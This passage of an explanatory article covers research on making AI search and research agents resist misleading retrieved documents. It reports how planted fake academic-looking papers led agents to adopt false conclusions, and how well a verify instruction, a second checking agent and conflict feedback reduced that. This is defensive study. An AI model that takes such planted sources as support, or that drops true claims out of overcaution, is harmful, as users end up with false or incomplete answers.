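Adding instructions takes much less work. Pradhan and Goley's general request to be critical had little effect, but Zhu and colleagues were more specific. They told the system to treat retrieved information as unverified and to support every important claim with a primary source or with independent sources that don't seem to repeat one another. If the evidence was weak or conflicting, the system had to qualify the claim or leave it out.

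Their other defence was a second agent that checked the finished report. It picked out the claims that mattered to the conclusion and searched for evidence on each. It kept the supported claims, corrected the contradicted ones, and qualified or removed the rest.

Zhu and colleagues tested both defences on DeerFlow with three models. All the misleading documents looked like academic papers from prestigious institutions. The table shows the percentage of reports that adopted the false conclusion.

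| Defence | Range across the three models | Intern-S1-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60–76 | 76 |
| Instruction to verify | 37–57 | 57 |
| Second agent | 20–58 | 58 |
| Both | 15–62 | 62 |

Each defence helped every model. Using both together worked best for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B, and in the best case only 15% of reports adopted the false conclusion. With Intern-S1-Pro, both together did slightly worse than either one alone, but the difference is four or five reports in 100, so it may be due to chance.

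Combining the instruction with the second agent gave no further gain. The instruction alone cut Intern-S1-Pro's rate from 76% to 57%, and the second agent alone cut it to 58%. If the two had failed on unrelated reports, using both would have cut the rate to about 43.5% (76% × 57/76 × 58/76), but the actual rate was 62%.

The likely reason is that the second agent wasn't independent. It ran on the same model as the first and searched the same collection, including the misleading documents, so it could find the false paper again and count it as support. A checker with a different model and search engine would be less likely to repeat the mistake.

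Telling a model exactly where its evidence conflicts can also help it check. Liu and colleagues had models answer multiple-choice questions from ten Google results, then identified which claims in each answer had documents both for and against them. They showed the models these conflicts and asked them to answer again. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Ordinary RAG | Instruction to weigh the evidence | Told about the conflicts |
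|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.9 | 86.8 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.2 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.6 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 80.9 | 82.3 | 83.2 |

The gains are modest, but on questions where the documents conflicted, the second look led Gemini to correct 37 of its 50 wrong answers and change only 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones.

This kind of feedback can show a model that sources conflict without helping it choose the right one. In one of the mistakes, a model had correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. After reviewing the conflicts, it switched to the wrong answer because several official-looking pages said that chewing was illegal.

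### The price of being careful

Checking takes time and money. Liu and colleagues' method compares every claim in an answer with every document, so a report with 20 claims and ten sources needs 200 comparisons. In one test with short answers, the method took about 9.7 seconds per item. That delay is reasonable for a medical question but hard to justify for a question about a film's running time. A developer could save the slower checks for answers that would do harm if wrong, or for searches where the first few pages disagree.

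Caution can also make an assistant leave out true information. Zhu and colleagues counted how often a false conclusion got into a report, but not how often their second agent removed a true one. An agent that deletes every claim it can't confirm would do very well on that measure, but it would leave out much of the information found only on a specialist site.

Filters have the same problem. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and a respected outlet's report multiplies the odds that it is true by 4. Three obscure sites independently report the opposite, and each report halves those odds. Together, the four reports make the odds 2 to 1 against the claim. If a filter keeps only the respected outlet, the assistant will be 80% sure of a claim that is probably false. Giving weaker sources a low weight is safer than removing them.

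Yao and colleagues point out that some highly authoritative official websites have a low PageRank because few other sites link to them, and that a respected academic blog can score below a mainstream news aggregator. A strict PageRank filter might therefore discard the only site with the text of the Act and keep a popular article that misstates the penalty.

Someone also has to choose the measure. PageRank favours sites that others link to, agreement favours the majority view, a model's own ratings reflect its training text, and a commercial rating reflects its seller's criteria. A measure built into a popular assistant applies to millions of people who didn't choose it and may not know about it. Developers could make the choice easier to challenge by publishing the ratings they use, letting site owners appeal, and showing users which pages a filter removed.
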